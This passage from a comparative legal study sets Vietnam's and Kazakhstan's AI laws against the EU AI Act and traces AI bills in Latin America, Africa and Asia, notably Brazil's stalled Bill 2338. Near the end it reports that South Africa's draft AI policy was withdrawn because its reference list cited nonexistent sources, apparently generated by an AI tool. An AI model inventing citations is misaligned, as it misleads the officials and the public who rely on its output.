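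The enacted law also dropped turnover-based fines. VietNamNet, a news site, reported that the draft allowed fines of up to 2 per cent of an organisation's previous year's revenue for serious violations. The enacted law gives no figure and requires the government to set administrative penalties. Baker McKenzie explained while the bill was pending that nobody can collect fines in Vietnam until the government issues a decree on sanctions. Decree 401, which Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) dates to 22 December 2026, is a sanctions decree for the wider digital technology industry. It caps fines on organisations at 200 million dong, less than US$8,000, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). Its offences include obstructing the lawful production of hardware or software and failing to supply data to an industry database,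 which have little to do with the duties in the AI law.

The Vietnamese law also has rules on compensation, which the EU Act does not. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim and can then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. For example, a clinic that bought a diagnostic tool would pay the injured patient first and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

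The incident reporting duty is also wider than the EU's. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, it covers all AI systems and requires a first report within 72 hours for urgent incidents and five working days for other serious ones. The EU duty applies to providers of high-risk systems and usually allows up to fifteen days, but only two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company selling in both markets could use one procedure only if it met the shorter deadline in each case.

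Ten of the Vietnamese law's 35 articles deal with infrastructure, research and support for business. They provide for a national AI fund, vouchers for computing time, industrial clusters, tax preferences and language models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages. The implementation plan described in VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund* schedules the fund for 2026–2027. One of these articles could create a conflict for foreign companies, because it requires important applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure if the prime minister lists them. A listed hospital system hosted in Singapore would have to move to that infrastructure even if it complied with the EU AI Act.

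Vietnam's regulatory sandbox combines support with supervision. Under the statute, good test results can count towards a conformity assessment or reduce a company's later obligations. A ministry official, Trần Anh Tú, explained in Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) that the certificate fixes the area, duration and scale of the trial, and does not in itself give a company the right to deploy the system afterwards. Participants can obtain relief from civil, criminal and administrative liability under the country's science and technology law. The EU's sandboxes protect companies from fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith, but leave them liable for damage to others.

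### Did the AI law replace the 2025 digital technology law?

Vietnam's Law on Digital Technology Industry took effect on 1 January 2026 with a whole chapter on AI. VietNamNet described its labelling duties, including a duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. Commentators disagreed about whether the chapter remained in force after the AI law followed two months later. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the chapter's provisions as still in force alongside the new law. Morrison Foerster's list of Vietnamese instruments also presents the earlier law as having a framework for AI. Baker McKenzie and the lawyers Le and Do describe the new law as replacing the chapter.

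Article 33 of the AI law repeals the 2025 law's AI chapter, Chapter IV, and four provisions elsewhere in that law. The old AI rules therefore applied only in January and February 2026, and a company's duties now come from the AI law. The rest of the 2025 law remains in force. AI companies can still use its incentives, which the AI law mentions, alongside the benefits in the AI law itself. Morrison Foerster also lists a sandbox for innovative products and services among the 2025 law's contents.

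### The models Vietnam's drafters named

VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the draft took its safeguards for high-risk systems from the EU and South Korea, and that its measures to foster development resembled Japan's. This is better evidence of borrowing than similar wording, but it also points to sources other than the EU. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, promotes and regulates AI in a single statute, as Vietnam's does. It also requires some foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative and has its own version of the exception for labels on creative works. Vietnam's version of that exception may have come directly from the EU Act or through South Korea's law.

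Vietnam's law moved further from the EU Act during drafting. The bill that VietNamNet described had a tier of unacceptable risk, as the EU Act does, but the enacted law does not. The enacted law also dropped the bill's revenue-based fines and wider foreign reach. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* still finds that much of the law's conceptual material came from the EU Act, which is a fair description of the tiers, roles and labelling rules but not of the high-risk list.

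### Kazakhstan's tiers and state systems

Kazakhstan's law also has three tiers, but they depend on what would happen if a system broke down or stopped. If a minimal-risk system fails, it barely affects its users. If a medium-risk system fails, it could make users' work less effective or cause moral harm or material damage. If a high-risk system fails, it could cause an emergency or have serious consequences for defence, the economy, infrastructure or human life.

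The EU's tiers depend on what a system is for. A CV-screening tool that runs without a fault but unfairly rejects women is a central case for the EU's high-risk rules. Under the Kazakh test, it would probably count as medium-risk at most, because shutting it down would only inconvenience recruiters. A system that keeps an electricity grid stable would be high-risk under both laws.

The Kazakh test makes more sense as cybersecurity law. The statute defines an AI system as an "object of information technology", and owners classify their systems under the general rules for such objects. A high-risk system must meet the same information-security requirements as state systems only if it is classed as critical information and communications infrastructure or is meant to create state electronic records. A private bank's fraud-detection system could therefore fall under government security standards.

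Kazakhstan also classifies systems by autonomy, which the EU Act does not. In a low-autonomy system, a person always makes the final choice, and in a medium-autonomy system, a person can correct or cancel the machine's decision. In a highly autonomous system, correction is impossible or excluded, and the statute leaves the conditions for such systems to other laws. The EU Act instead requires human oversight of every high-risk system. Kazakhstan's law also distinguishes between open, closed and local systems. Confidential data must generally stay in local systems, which run on the owner's infrastructure without a connection to public networks.

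Kazakhstan's law places duties on a system's "owner" and "holder", terms from property law, whereas the EU Act uses "provider" and "deployer". The Kazakh terms work well enough when a company runs software it owns, but they are harder to apply when a bank in Almaty builds a service on a model that an American company runs from its own data centre. The American company owns the model, but the bank may be the holder of the finished service or only a user, with fewer duties. The law also does not require foreign owners to appoint a local representative.

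### The clauses Kazakhstan borrowed

The EU Act's influence is clearest in the bans. Kazakhstan prohibits manipulative techniques, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, using biometric data to sort people by race or belief for discriminatory purposes, and emotion recognition without consent. The social-scoring clause covers classifying people "over a certain period of time based on their social behaviour", the same wording as the EU Act, and lists almost the same personal characteristics.

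The EU bans social scoring only when it leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated context. Kazakhstan's ban is broader because it omits those conditions, but it exempts anything that other Kazakh laws allow. Kazakhstan's parliament could therefore authorise a scoring scheme that the EU would prohibit.

Kazakhstan and the EU each ban some uses of emotion recognition that the other's ban doesn't cover. An employer in Kazakhstan may analyse the emotions of workers who consent, while the EU bans this in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. A shop that analyses customers' emotions from their faces without their consent breaks the Kazakh ban but not the EU one, although other EU rules apply.

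The Kazakh list omits three EU prohibitions: predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Vietnam's list omits these three and the ban on social scoring. Both laws include the EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation but omit those that would most restrain the police.

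The article on risk management is an even closer copy. It describes a continuous process across a system's life and lists three of the EU Act's four steps in the same order: identify known and foreseeable risks, assess them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt targeted measures. It omits the step concerning data gathered after a product's launch. The one large change is that Kazakhstan applies these steps to all AI systems, while the EU applies them only to high-risk ones. The Kazakh article also calls for an update at least once a year. On paper, even the owner of a simple recommendation tool must comply.

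There is no compulsory conformity assessment to check any of this. Instead, industry ministries publish lists of "trusted" high-risk systems. An owner must have a system audited to get it listed, but can still sell it without applying.

Kazakhstan also narrowed the labelling rule. It requires machine-readable marks and visible warnings on content that imitates a real person or shows events that never happened, whereas the EU requires marks on synthetic content more generally. But Kazakh users must be told when AI has produced any goods, work or service, which could include an accountant's letter drafted with a chatbot.

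Kazakhstan's AI law lets developers train models on copyrighted works unless the author or rights holder has prohibited it in machine-readable form. The EU has a similar opt-out in its 2019 copyright directive. Batakliev (2026) notes in *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law* that the law fills gaps in Kazakhstan's Copyright Law without directly amending it. The responsible ministry decides how machine-readable notices work, so a European newspaper's signal to AI crawlers may have no effect in Kazakhstan if the ministry prescribes another format. The same article of the law also protects creative prompts as works in their own right, which the EU AI Act does not do.

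The statute leaves penalties to other legislation. A companion law, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), amended existing acts on the same day and has the next number in the register.

The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), an association of former Soviet republics that includes Kazakhstan, is another possible source for Kazakhstan's law. Its Interparliamentary Assembly writes model laws that members may use or ignore, and it adopted one on AI technologies in April 2025, seven months before Kazakhstan's president signed the national law. The timing is the only evidence of influence so far, since the Kazakh statute does not mention the model law. The statute's bans and risk-management steps match the EU Act, and its tiers rest on Kazakhstan's own technology rules, so any CIS influence is more likely to be in the autonomy levels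 or the split between open, closed and local systems. *About the Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"* (Turetskiy, 2025) records that the Senate sent the bill back to the lower house with amendments. These may have removed signs of CIS influence, so the version first introduced would be a better one to compare with the model law.

### Peru and El Salvador

Peru is a rare case of a country that made AI rules both before and after the EU adopted its Act. The 2023 statute, Law 31814, promotes AI for economic and social development. Its short list of principles includes risk-based security standards, but the law doesn't list high-risk uses or impose duties on providers. The 2025 regulation, Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, prohibits uses that include deceptive manipulation and mass surveillance without a legal basis. Its high-risk uses include hiring, education, credit and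 access to social programmes, all of which also appear in Annex III of the EU Act. It places duties on "developers" and "implementers", a division close to the EU's.

The timing makes European influence likely, though Peru's legislators could already have read the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The law and its implementing rules differ partly because they are different kinds of instrument. Congress wanted a statement of support for AI, while the officials who had to turn it into rules needed a source for their categories.

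Peru's constitution lets the executive issue regulations under a statute, but they may not breach or distort it. A company could argue that a five-article promotional statute does not authorise the regulation's detailed bans and duties for private business. Under Peruvian administrative law, only a statute can give an authority the power to punish, so the regulation could not create its own fines. Peru therefore has categories like those in the EU AI Act but no equivalent sanctions, and must rely on existing laws on data and consumer protection.

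El Salvador's Legislative Decree 234, the Law for the Promotion of Artificial Intelligence and Technologies, supports research and development and creates an agency to lead the work, whereas the EU Act starts from categories of risk. The decree complements a 2023 law that exempts technology companies, including AI developers, from several taxes for fifteen years. In terms of the competition theory, El Salvador is using its legislation to compete for investment, and copying the EU's high-risk chapter would have worked against that aim.

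### The elements compared

In the table, "dropped" means that an EU element is absent, whether or not the drafters considered it. El Salvador's decree has no column because it shares too little with the EU Act for a useful comparison.

| Element of the EU Act | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Copied, from the EU or the OECD | Altered: an information technology object that runs on AI models | Copied, first from the OECD |
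| Risk tiers | Altered: three tiers, with prohibited acts listed separately | Altered: three tiers based on the effects of failure; autonomy levels added | Altered: prohibited and high-risk uses |
| Banned practices | Altered: manipulation and exploitation kept, social scoring and biometric bans dropped | Altered: several clauses copied closely, police restrictions dropped | Altered: partial overlap |
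| High-risk list | Altered: 46 systems, mostly in transport | Dropped: owners apply general technology rules | Altered: many of the same subjects |
| Provider and deployer | Copied; developer added | Dropped: owner, holder and user instead | Altered: developer and implementer |
| Risk management | Copied in shorter form | Copied closely, then extended to all systems | Altered: lighter duties |
| Conformity assessment | Copied: self-assessment or outside certification | Dropped: optional audit for a trusted list | Dropped |
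| Labelling of AI output | Copied, except machine-readable marks on text | Altered: narrower for synthetic media, wider for goods and services | Altered: information for users |
| Representatives for foreign providers | Altered: required only for some high-risk systems | Dropped | Dropped |
| Fines based on turnover | Dropped after appearing in a draft | Dropped: other laws set liability | Dropped |
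| Sandbox | Copied; possible relief from later duties added | Altered: trials on a national AI platform | Altered: encouraged in general terms |
| Industrial policy | Added: fund, vouchers, clusters, national infrastructure | Added: state platform and priority access to computing | Added: the statute's main purpose |

Vietnam adopted the EU AI Act's framework but used its own list within it, while Kazakhstan added individual clauses from the Act to its own framework. A company with a complete EU compliance file would recognize the headings in Vietnam's law but would have to classify its product again. In Kazakhstan, the company would first have to work out whether it was an owner or a holder, and could then reuse its risk-management file almost unchanged.

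A count of shared phrases would miss this difference, and could easily make Kazakhstan's social-scoring clause look like the most European provision in either law, even though an exception lets parliament override it. The count also would not show where the shared wording came from, since the definition of AI could have come from the OECD and the label for creative works from South Korea.

### When the EU changes the original

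None of these laws incorporates the EU Act by reference, so amendments to the Act don't change Vietnam's or Kazakhstan's law, including any clauses copied from the EU text.

The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the AI Act's Annex III rules from August 2026 to December 2027, so Vietnam's deadlines for existing systems now come first. When Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2025, the European rules were due well before those deadlines, and Vietnamese companies could expect to learn from European standards and early decisions. They must now comply without European technical standards to follow. Vietnam could postpone its own rules too, or write its own standards and risk a conflict with the European ones later.

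Laws modelled on the EU AI Act also don't pick up prohibitions the EU adds later. The EU banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes after all four countries had legislated. Kazakhstan's law may partly cover these systems anyway, because it prohibits AI systems that create content banned by other Kazakh laws. If parliament outlaws such images, the AI ban will automatically extend to systems that create them. Vietnam's prohibition on using AI for illegal acts works in a similar way. Open-ended clauses like these adjust to changes in domestic law, but they give companies less warning of what is forbidden.

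The same wording can also come to mean different things in different countries without any amendment. European courts and the Commission will gradually decide what "manipulative" means or how much human oversight is enough. Their decisions do not bind a judge in Kazakhstan, who may interpret the same sentence using local cases or have no cases to consult. A regulator could choose to follow European guidance, but the borrowed text does not require it.

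Legislators may copy a version that the EU has abandoned. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI by a list of programming techniques, had no chapter on general-purpose models and set the highest fine at 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The adopted Act changed all three. In its comment on Vietnam's 2025 draft, Baker McKenzie wondered whether the country would adopt a cap of 6 per cent for severe breaches, which suggests that the older figure was still in circulation. Such leftovers can show researchers which version a drafter worked from.

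Countries that set the details by decree can catch up more easily. Vietnam's prime minister could add hiring tools to the high-risk list without returning to the National Assembly, and Peru's government could change which uses count as high-risk by issuing another supreme decree. The same power would let a later Vietnamese prime minister take credit scoring off the list.

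## Legislative histories: bills in Latin America, Africa and Asia

Latin American legislators have introduced far more AI bills than they have passed. The unpassed bills are still useful evidence because amendments, committee reports and lobbying letters can show who introduced a clause from foreign law, who objected to it and what survived, which a finished statute rarely shows.

### Counting the bills

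Researchers disagree widely about how many AI bills there are, mostly because they count different things. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Latin America*, a study by Silva and Garcia for UNIRIO, a federal university in Rio de Janeiro, found 157 bills on the websites of national legislatures. It excluded 33 that had left the legislative process. Brazil accounts for 94 of the remaining 124.

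In *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues, 2025), the consultancy Niubox counted 193 initiatives introduced between January 2021 and 15 September 2025, including 49 in Argentina, 48 in Mexico and only 21 in Brazil. The large gap between Niubox's and UNIRIO's totals for Brazil is probably due to differences in what each team counted as an AI bill. UNIRIO's total includes, for example, a bill that would guarantee older customers the right to speak to a person when they call.

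In *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism*, Smart (2025) made another count using a keyword search of congressional databases.

| Study | Countries | Items | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Garcia | 10 | 124 | Bills from the executive, withdrawn bills, all of Mexico |
| Fernández de Córdova and colleagues | 13 | 193 | 29 archived bills, which they report separately |
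| Smart | 11 | 77 | Resolutions and declarations, anything after 21 January 2025 |

Silva and Garcia left out bills from presidents and ministries, which is an important exclusion because a government with a majority is often better placed to pass a law than a single deputy. Smart read each bill only as its sponsor introduced it, so the study cannot show what committees later cut.

A minority of the bills attempt to write a national AI Act. Silva and Garcia classed 44 bills as criminal, 41 as regulatory, 27 as civil and 12 as other. The criminal bills typically punish sexual deepfakes or raise the sentence for an offence committed with AI. Niubox counted 193 initiatives, of which 37, about a fifth, propose a general legal framework. Only these 37 could plausibly reproduce the European design as a whole.

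Silva and Garcia measured the bills' alignment with foreign models by checking them for concepts that match those in the EU AI Act. They found that bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia treat risk similarly, and that those in Brazil, Chile and Colombia come closest to the European terms for providers, deployers and distributors. Only Brazil defines systemic risk.

A weakness of this method is that it counts a match with EU terms even when the drafter took the words from the OECD. Silva and Garcia did not run the same test with vocabulary from the OECD or any other source. They acknowledge that similar wording does not establish a Brussels effect and call for further research on where the wording came from.

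### Many drafts, few laws

Of the 193 initiatives in the Niubox count, 120 were under discussion in September 2025, 63 had not yet been debated, one awaited promulgation and nine were in force. The nine in force make up under 5 per cent of the total, or about 4 per cent if the 29 archived bills are included. Elsewhere, the same report lists only five laws in force.

These studies do not establish that most bills never pass, because many date from a surge in the second half of 2024 and had been before parliament for about a year when the count ended. The studies also give no pass rate for bills on other subjects. If legislatures in the region pass only a small share of all the bills that members introduce, AI bills may be doing no worse than average.

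Anda Bologa argued in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, that the EU AI Act has few copycats. The low pass rate helps to explain this claim, which seems at odds with all this drafting. She found that Peru stood out for passing laws that echo the European approach, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Britain, Japan, Singapore and others had chosen lighter rules. Her list does not include Vietnam or Kazakhstan, which both legislated at the end of 2025. Canada's bill had lapsed in January 2025, when its Parliament was prorogued.

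Bologa gives three explanations. The Act is hard to understand because it combines product-safety checks, rights tests and voluntary codes. The EU also acted before international efforts at the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe had settled. Finally, companies bear much of the Act's cost before they have sold anything.

Despite these reasons not to copy the Act, many of the 37 general frameworks are directly inspired by it, according to Fernández de Córdova and colleagues. Legislators are evidently willing to draft on the European model but have difficulty getting a majority to pass the result. "Few copycats" is therefore a fair description of enacted laws in large economies, but not of bills.

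### Brazil: from the jurists' draft to the Senate

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 has the fullest record of any of these bills. In 2021 the Chamber of Deputies passed an earlier bill by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck. According to *Brazil's AI Act*, by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, civil society groups and legal scholars thought that this bill protected fundamental rights too weakly. In 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to write a more comprehensive bill.

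Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, led the commission with the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) reports that much of the private sector wanted a law of general principles with no risk tiers. The jurists chose risk tiers anyway. Zanatta and Rielli's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, contributed to the draft, so they know the process first-hand but are not neutral about what later happened to the draft.

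In Brazil, legal experts appointed by the Senate introduced the European model while the EU's own text was still a proposal. Companies did not ask for it, which counts against the idea that multinationals spread the rules abroad by lobbying.

The jurists' draft differs from the EU Act in having a chapter of individual rights. Anyone affected by an AI system has rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, and people affected by a high-risk system can also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. The EU Act has only a limited right to an explanation and otherwise relies mostly on duties for companies. The Senate's text caps fines at 50 million reais or 2 per cent of Brazilian revenue, the same figures as in Brazil's 2018 data-protection law.

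Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft in 2023. The committee examining it was due to vote in July 2024, but its chairman, Carlos Viana, postponed the vote indefinitely, arguing that it should wait until after the October municipal elections (Congresso em Foco, *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial*, 2024). Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur responsible for the committee's text, then rewrote parts of it several times. The table draws on Zanatta and Rielli, except for the entry on credit scoring, which comes from Barbieri Advogados.

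| Provision | What happened in the Senate | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| One central AI authority | Replaced by a network of existing regulators | Businesses in several sectors |
| Limits on mass layoffs; a role for workers in impact assessments | Removed in November 2024 | National Confederation of Industry (CNI) |
| Copyright rules | Kept, despite amendments to delete them | Artists, journalists and the audiovisual sector |
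| Threats to "information integrity" as a ground for adding high-risk uses | Removed in December 2024 | The rapporteur, citing freedom of expression |
| Duty on developers of generative AI to deal with foreseeable risks before sale | Removed in December 2024 | No one named |
| Credit scoring as a high-risk use | Left out of the high-risk list | No one named |

The evidence about motive is strongest for the deletion of the workers' provisions. Zanatta and Rielli name the organisation that asked for the deletion before it was made, and Barbieri Advogados independently attribute it to lobbying by industry confederations. The evidence is weaker for the omission of credit scoring. Banks had an obvious interest in the omission, and the banking federation, Febraban, publicly supported the final report, but that support does not show that Febraban wrote or requested the omission. This is also one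 of the clearest places where the Brazilian bill is less strict than its EU model, which treats credit scoring as high-risk.

The Brazilian drafters were ahead of Europe on one point. The Senate text bans AI systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material, while the matching EU ban applies only from December 2026. The EU's 2024 Act had no such ban for the drafters to copy, though nothing suggests that the EU took the idea from Brazil.

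The committee approved the text on 5 December 2024 and the full Senate on 10 December, after almost 200 amendments and a deal between the parties, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The votes were symbolic, which in Brazil means that nobody records how each member voted. Without a roll call, the record does not show which senators accepted the European framework on its merits and which accepted it as part of the deal, though law firms often describe the Senate's approval as unanimous.

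### The dispute over paying for training data

The most contested part of Brazil's bill, added by the Senate, would require companies that use protected works to train AI systems to compensate the owners, who could bargain collectively. The amount would depend partly on the company's size and on the effects on competition. The EU AI Act has no equivalent requirement. Like the EU, Brazil would also require developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used in training and would let rights holders object to the use of their works.

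The payment rule would cover rights holders who live in Brazil, whatever their nationality. Research bodies, museums, archives, libraries and educational institutions would be exempt if they had lawful access and no commercial purpose. A university with lawful access to a newspaper's archive could therefore train a research model on it without paying, while a company that used the same archive to build a commercial chatbot would have to pay the newspaper.

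Artists campaigned for these rules. The singer Marisa Monte called for clear copyright provisions, and Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso and the actress Fernanda Torres signed a letter to the senators. Senator Marcos Rogério proposed removing copyright from the bill because he considered it too complex to settle there, but Gomes rejected his amendments. The law firm Barbieri Advogados expects the Chamber to change the copyright section, which technology companies strongly opposed.

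The argument continued in August 2026, when Congress's advisory council on media held a hearing on it. According to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026), Sérgio Branco of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro called transparency about training data essential and warned against requirements that would discourage companies from developing models in Brazil.

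He has reason to worry, because a charge on training is easiest to collect from developers who train in Brazil. The bill also applies to foreign companies whose systems have effects in Brazil, but a Brazilian regulator would find it much harder to establish what an American developer did in a data centre in Virginia. If only local firms ended up paying, the rule would favour the foreign companies it was meant to charge.

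The copyright provisions are one reason the bill has stalled, and they are a Brazilian addition. This makes the delay hard to explain simply as Brazil struggling to adapt European rules, as critics of the Brussels effect might.

### Brazil: the Chamber's missed dates

The Senate's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, shows that the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. Congresso em Foco reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee that May and chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro as its rapporteur. The Chamber held twelve public hearings between May and September.

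The Senate's text raised a constitutional problem. It gave new powers to the national data-protection authority, but in Brazil only the executive may propose a law that creates or reorganises parts of the administration. A court might therefore have struck those provisions down even if both houses had passed them. To avoid this, the executive sent Congress a companion bill in December 2025 to establish the regulatory system. Congress now has to combine the two texts.

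Motta and Ribeiro agreed that the rapporteur's opinion would be due on 19 May 2026 and that the full Chamber would vote on 27 May, but neither happened. The law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes this to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar.

*Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports the reasons Motta himself gave on 9 June for ruling out a vote that week: Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate. Agreement with the Senate matters because any change the Chamber makes will send the bill back there. By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do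 Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

The bill remained deadlocked after the elections. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) listed it as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. It was still stalled there on 23 November, when Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, described an informal group of deputies aligned with the large technology companies. According to Leitão, the companies aim to delay the vote for as long as possible, then remove the bill's substance and leave the difficult subjects to later regulation.

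Leitão's column is an opinion piece, and most of its detail concerns another bill, on competition in digital markets. He says industry associations handed out letters in deputies' offices, but those letters were about the competition bill. His account is good evidence of organised opposition to rules for platforms, but weaker evidence that the same group is the main reason the AI bill has not advanced. The unfinished report, the constitutional defect and the copyright dispute might have been enough to stall it.

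The Chamber had not voted on the bill by the start of December 2026. The bill will not lapse when the new Congress takes office in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills that come from the Senate. But the special committee ends with the current Congress, so a new committee, perhaps with a new rapporteur, may have to take up the work.

Meanwhile, parts of what the bill covers are becoming law by other routes. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a narrower bill on consumers' rights. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), it covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination. TozziniFreire also describes binding rules from individual regulators. Since August 2026 the medical council has prohibited AI systems from giving a diagnosis directly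 to a patient, and telecommunications companies must follow eight principles when they use AI. A company that waits for the general law could already be breaking a rule for its sector.

### Trade pressure from the United States

American companies objected to the Brazilian bill well before the Senate voted. In July 2024 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) criticised Bill 2338 in comments on a US-Brazil trade dialogue. It wanted the dialogue to promote "interoperable approaches to AI governance" and presented the bill as an example of what to avoid.

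The US government has since put heavy pressure on Brazil over its broader digital policy. On 1 June 2026 the Office of the United States Trade Representative, USTR (2026), determined that several Brazilian practices were unreasonable and burdened American commerce, including measures on digital trade and electronic payments. On 15 July USTR announced a 25 per cent tariff on certain Brazilian goods. The grievances also included ethanol, deforestation and intellectual property, and the announcement's summary of them does not mention AI regulation.

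Other official complaints have the same gap. The annual US report on trade barriers, published in March 2026, devoted eight pages to Brazil. The Rio Times (2026) lists the report's targets as the state-run payment network Pix, the competition bill, taxes on small parcels and rules for social media. Leitão writes that twenty Republican members of Congress asked the White House to prioritize a Brazilian bill in trade talks, but the context suggests that they too meant the competition bill.

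The documented pressure on the AI bill itself therefore comes from an industry association, while the US government's threats and tariffs concern related subjects. Brazilian deputies could reasonably fear that an AI law would be targeted next, but it is harder to show that this fear delayed the vote. Motta did not mention trade among his reasons in June, and the Chamber had already missed its May date when USTR issued its determination. Private conversations about tariffs would not appear in this record, so the fear may still have contributed to the delay.

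American interests are also divided over the bill. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, a coalition of US copyright industries, wants Brazil's AI proposals to meet the intellectual property standards set out in the G7's Hiroshima process, and asks Brazil to abandon proposals for an additional right to remuneration in its copyright law (IIPA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Special 301 Report* quotes the US trade office as supporting legal frameworks that respect copyright, along with "voluntary licensing regimes". American film studios and chatbot developers could want opposite things from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, and a compulsory payment to creators living in Brazil might suit neither.

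### Chile and Colombia

In Chile, President Gabriel Boric's administration sent Congress a general AI bill in May 2024, and Congress merged it with an earlier proposal from deputies. According to Fernández de Córdova and colleagues, the bill is inspired by the EU AI Act. It sorts systems into four risk levels (unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk) and sets fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, or more than 1.3 billion pesos (around US$1.4 million), a small fraction of the European maximum.

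Chile's Chamber of Deputies approved the bill in general on 4 August 2025. This meant that deputies accepted the idea of the law and sent the text back to committee to work through the individual articles. The Senate still had to consider it. Academic critics argued that the European standards were poorly suited to Chilean conditions, given the state's limited money and administrative capacity. Boric, whose government had proposed the bill, left office in March 2026.

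A change of government also makes the future of Colombia's Bill 025 of 2026 uncertain. Members of Congress from the Historic Pact introduced it shortly before their party left power in August 2026, and it is now before the House of Representatives. The bill's duties for developers, providers and deployers include risk and impact assessments, human oversight and monitoring. The science ministry would be the national AI authority and could update the list of high-risk uses after a public consultation.

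The main criticism of Colombia's bill, made in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act* (Arias Rivera, 2026), is that the country can copy the EU's duties but not the authorities, experts and money that support them. Arias Rivera also thinks the duties may fall on the wrong companies. A small Colombian firm that builds its service on a foreign model may have no access to the model's training data or test results, so it could be legally responsible for assessing a model it cannot examine, while the law might have little effect on the foreign developer.

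That is the transplant effect applied to a single bill, and it is a more persuasive argument for inspectors and budgets than for waiting. Arias Rivera accepts that the bill's purpose is legitimate and that Colombia needs rules, because AI already affects work, public administration and fundamental rights. Governments rarely hire enforcement staff before a law is passed. Brazil passed its data-protection law in 2018, and according to Barbieri Advogados, its authority started work in 2020 and issued its first significant sanction in 2023. If Brazil had waited for a capable regulator before passing the law, it might still lack both.

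A small firm has little chance of persuading a large foreign developer to hand over test results. Legislation may be the best remedy, since a statute could require the developer to supply them as a condition of selling in Colombia. The EU Act partly takes this approach by requiring providers to give deployers instructions and information. It is uncertain whether Colombia could enforce such a duty, because a developer might leave a market of that size, but a bill that put the duty on the provider would at least place it on the party that has the information.

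### Kenya, South Africa, Thailand and the Philippines

Brazil is a poor guide to how these bills develop elsewhere. It has a large technology market, a Congress that publishes its amendments, and well-organised groups on every side that comment on each draft. In much of Africa and Asia, the public record is a draft and a few official statements, so it is easier to see that a bill's regulatory model changed than to find out who changed it.

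Kenyan bills have taken two quite different approaches to regulating AI. In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya, a professional body, drafted a bill to set up a statutory society that would register and license people who work in robotics and AI. The bill owed little to the EU's AI Act, which regulates systems and does not license engineers. Developers objected that licensing would keep newcomers out, and the bill stalled. In 2026 Karen Nyamu sponsored a Senate bill that sorts AI systems by risk and is much closer to the AI Act.

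Nigeria, like Kenya, was still at the drafting stage in July 2026. Its drafters have put AI provisions into a wider bill on the digital economy and electronic government, so the country could get binding AI rules without passing a separate AI law like Vietnam's.

South Africa does not yet have an AI bill. Its communications department published a policy framework in 2024 and a full draft policy in April 2026. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft later that month after journalists found that its reference list included nonexistent academic sources, apparently generated by an AI tool. The department then had to redraft the policy. The invented references make foreign influence on the draft unusually difficult to trace, because they don't show what the drafters read.

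Thailand's government borrowed from the European model and then moved away from it. In 2022 the office responsible for national digital policy published a draft decree with prohibited and high-risk categories that resembled those in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. At that point Thailand would have looked like a clear case of the Brussels effect. The principles that its electronic transactions agency put out for comment in 2025 were lighter. They let sector regulators decide which uses to prohibit or treat as high-risk, an approach closer to Brazil's reliance on existing regulators.

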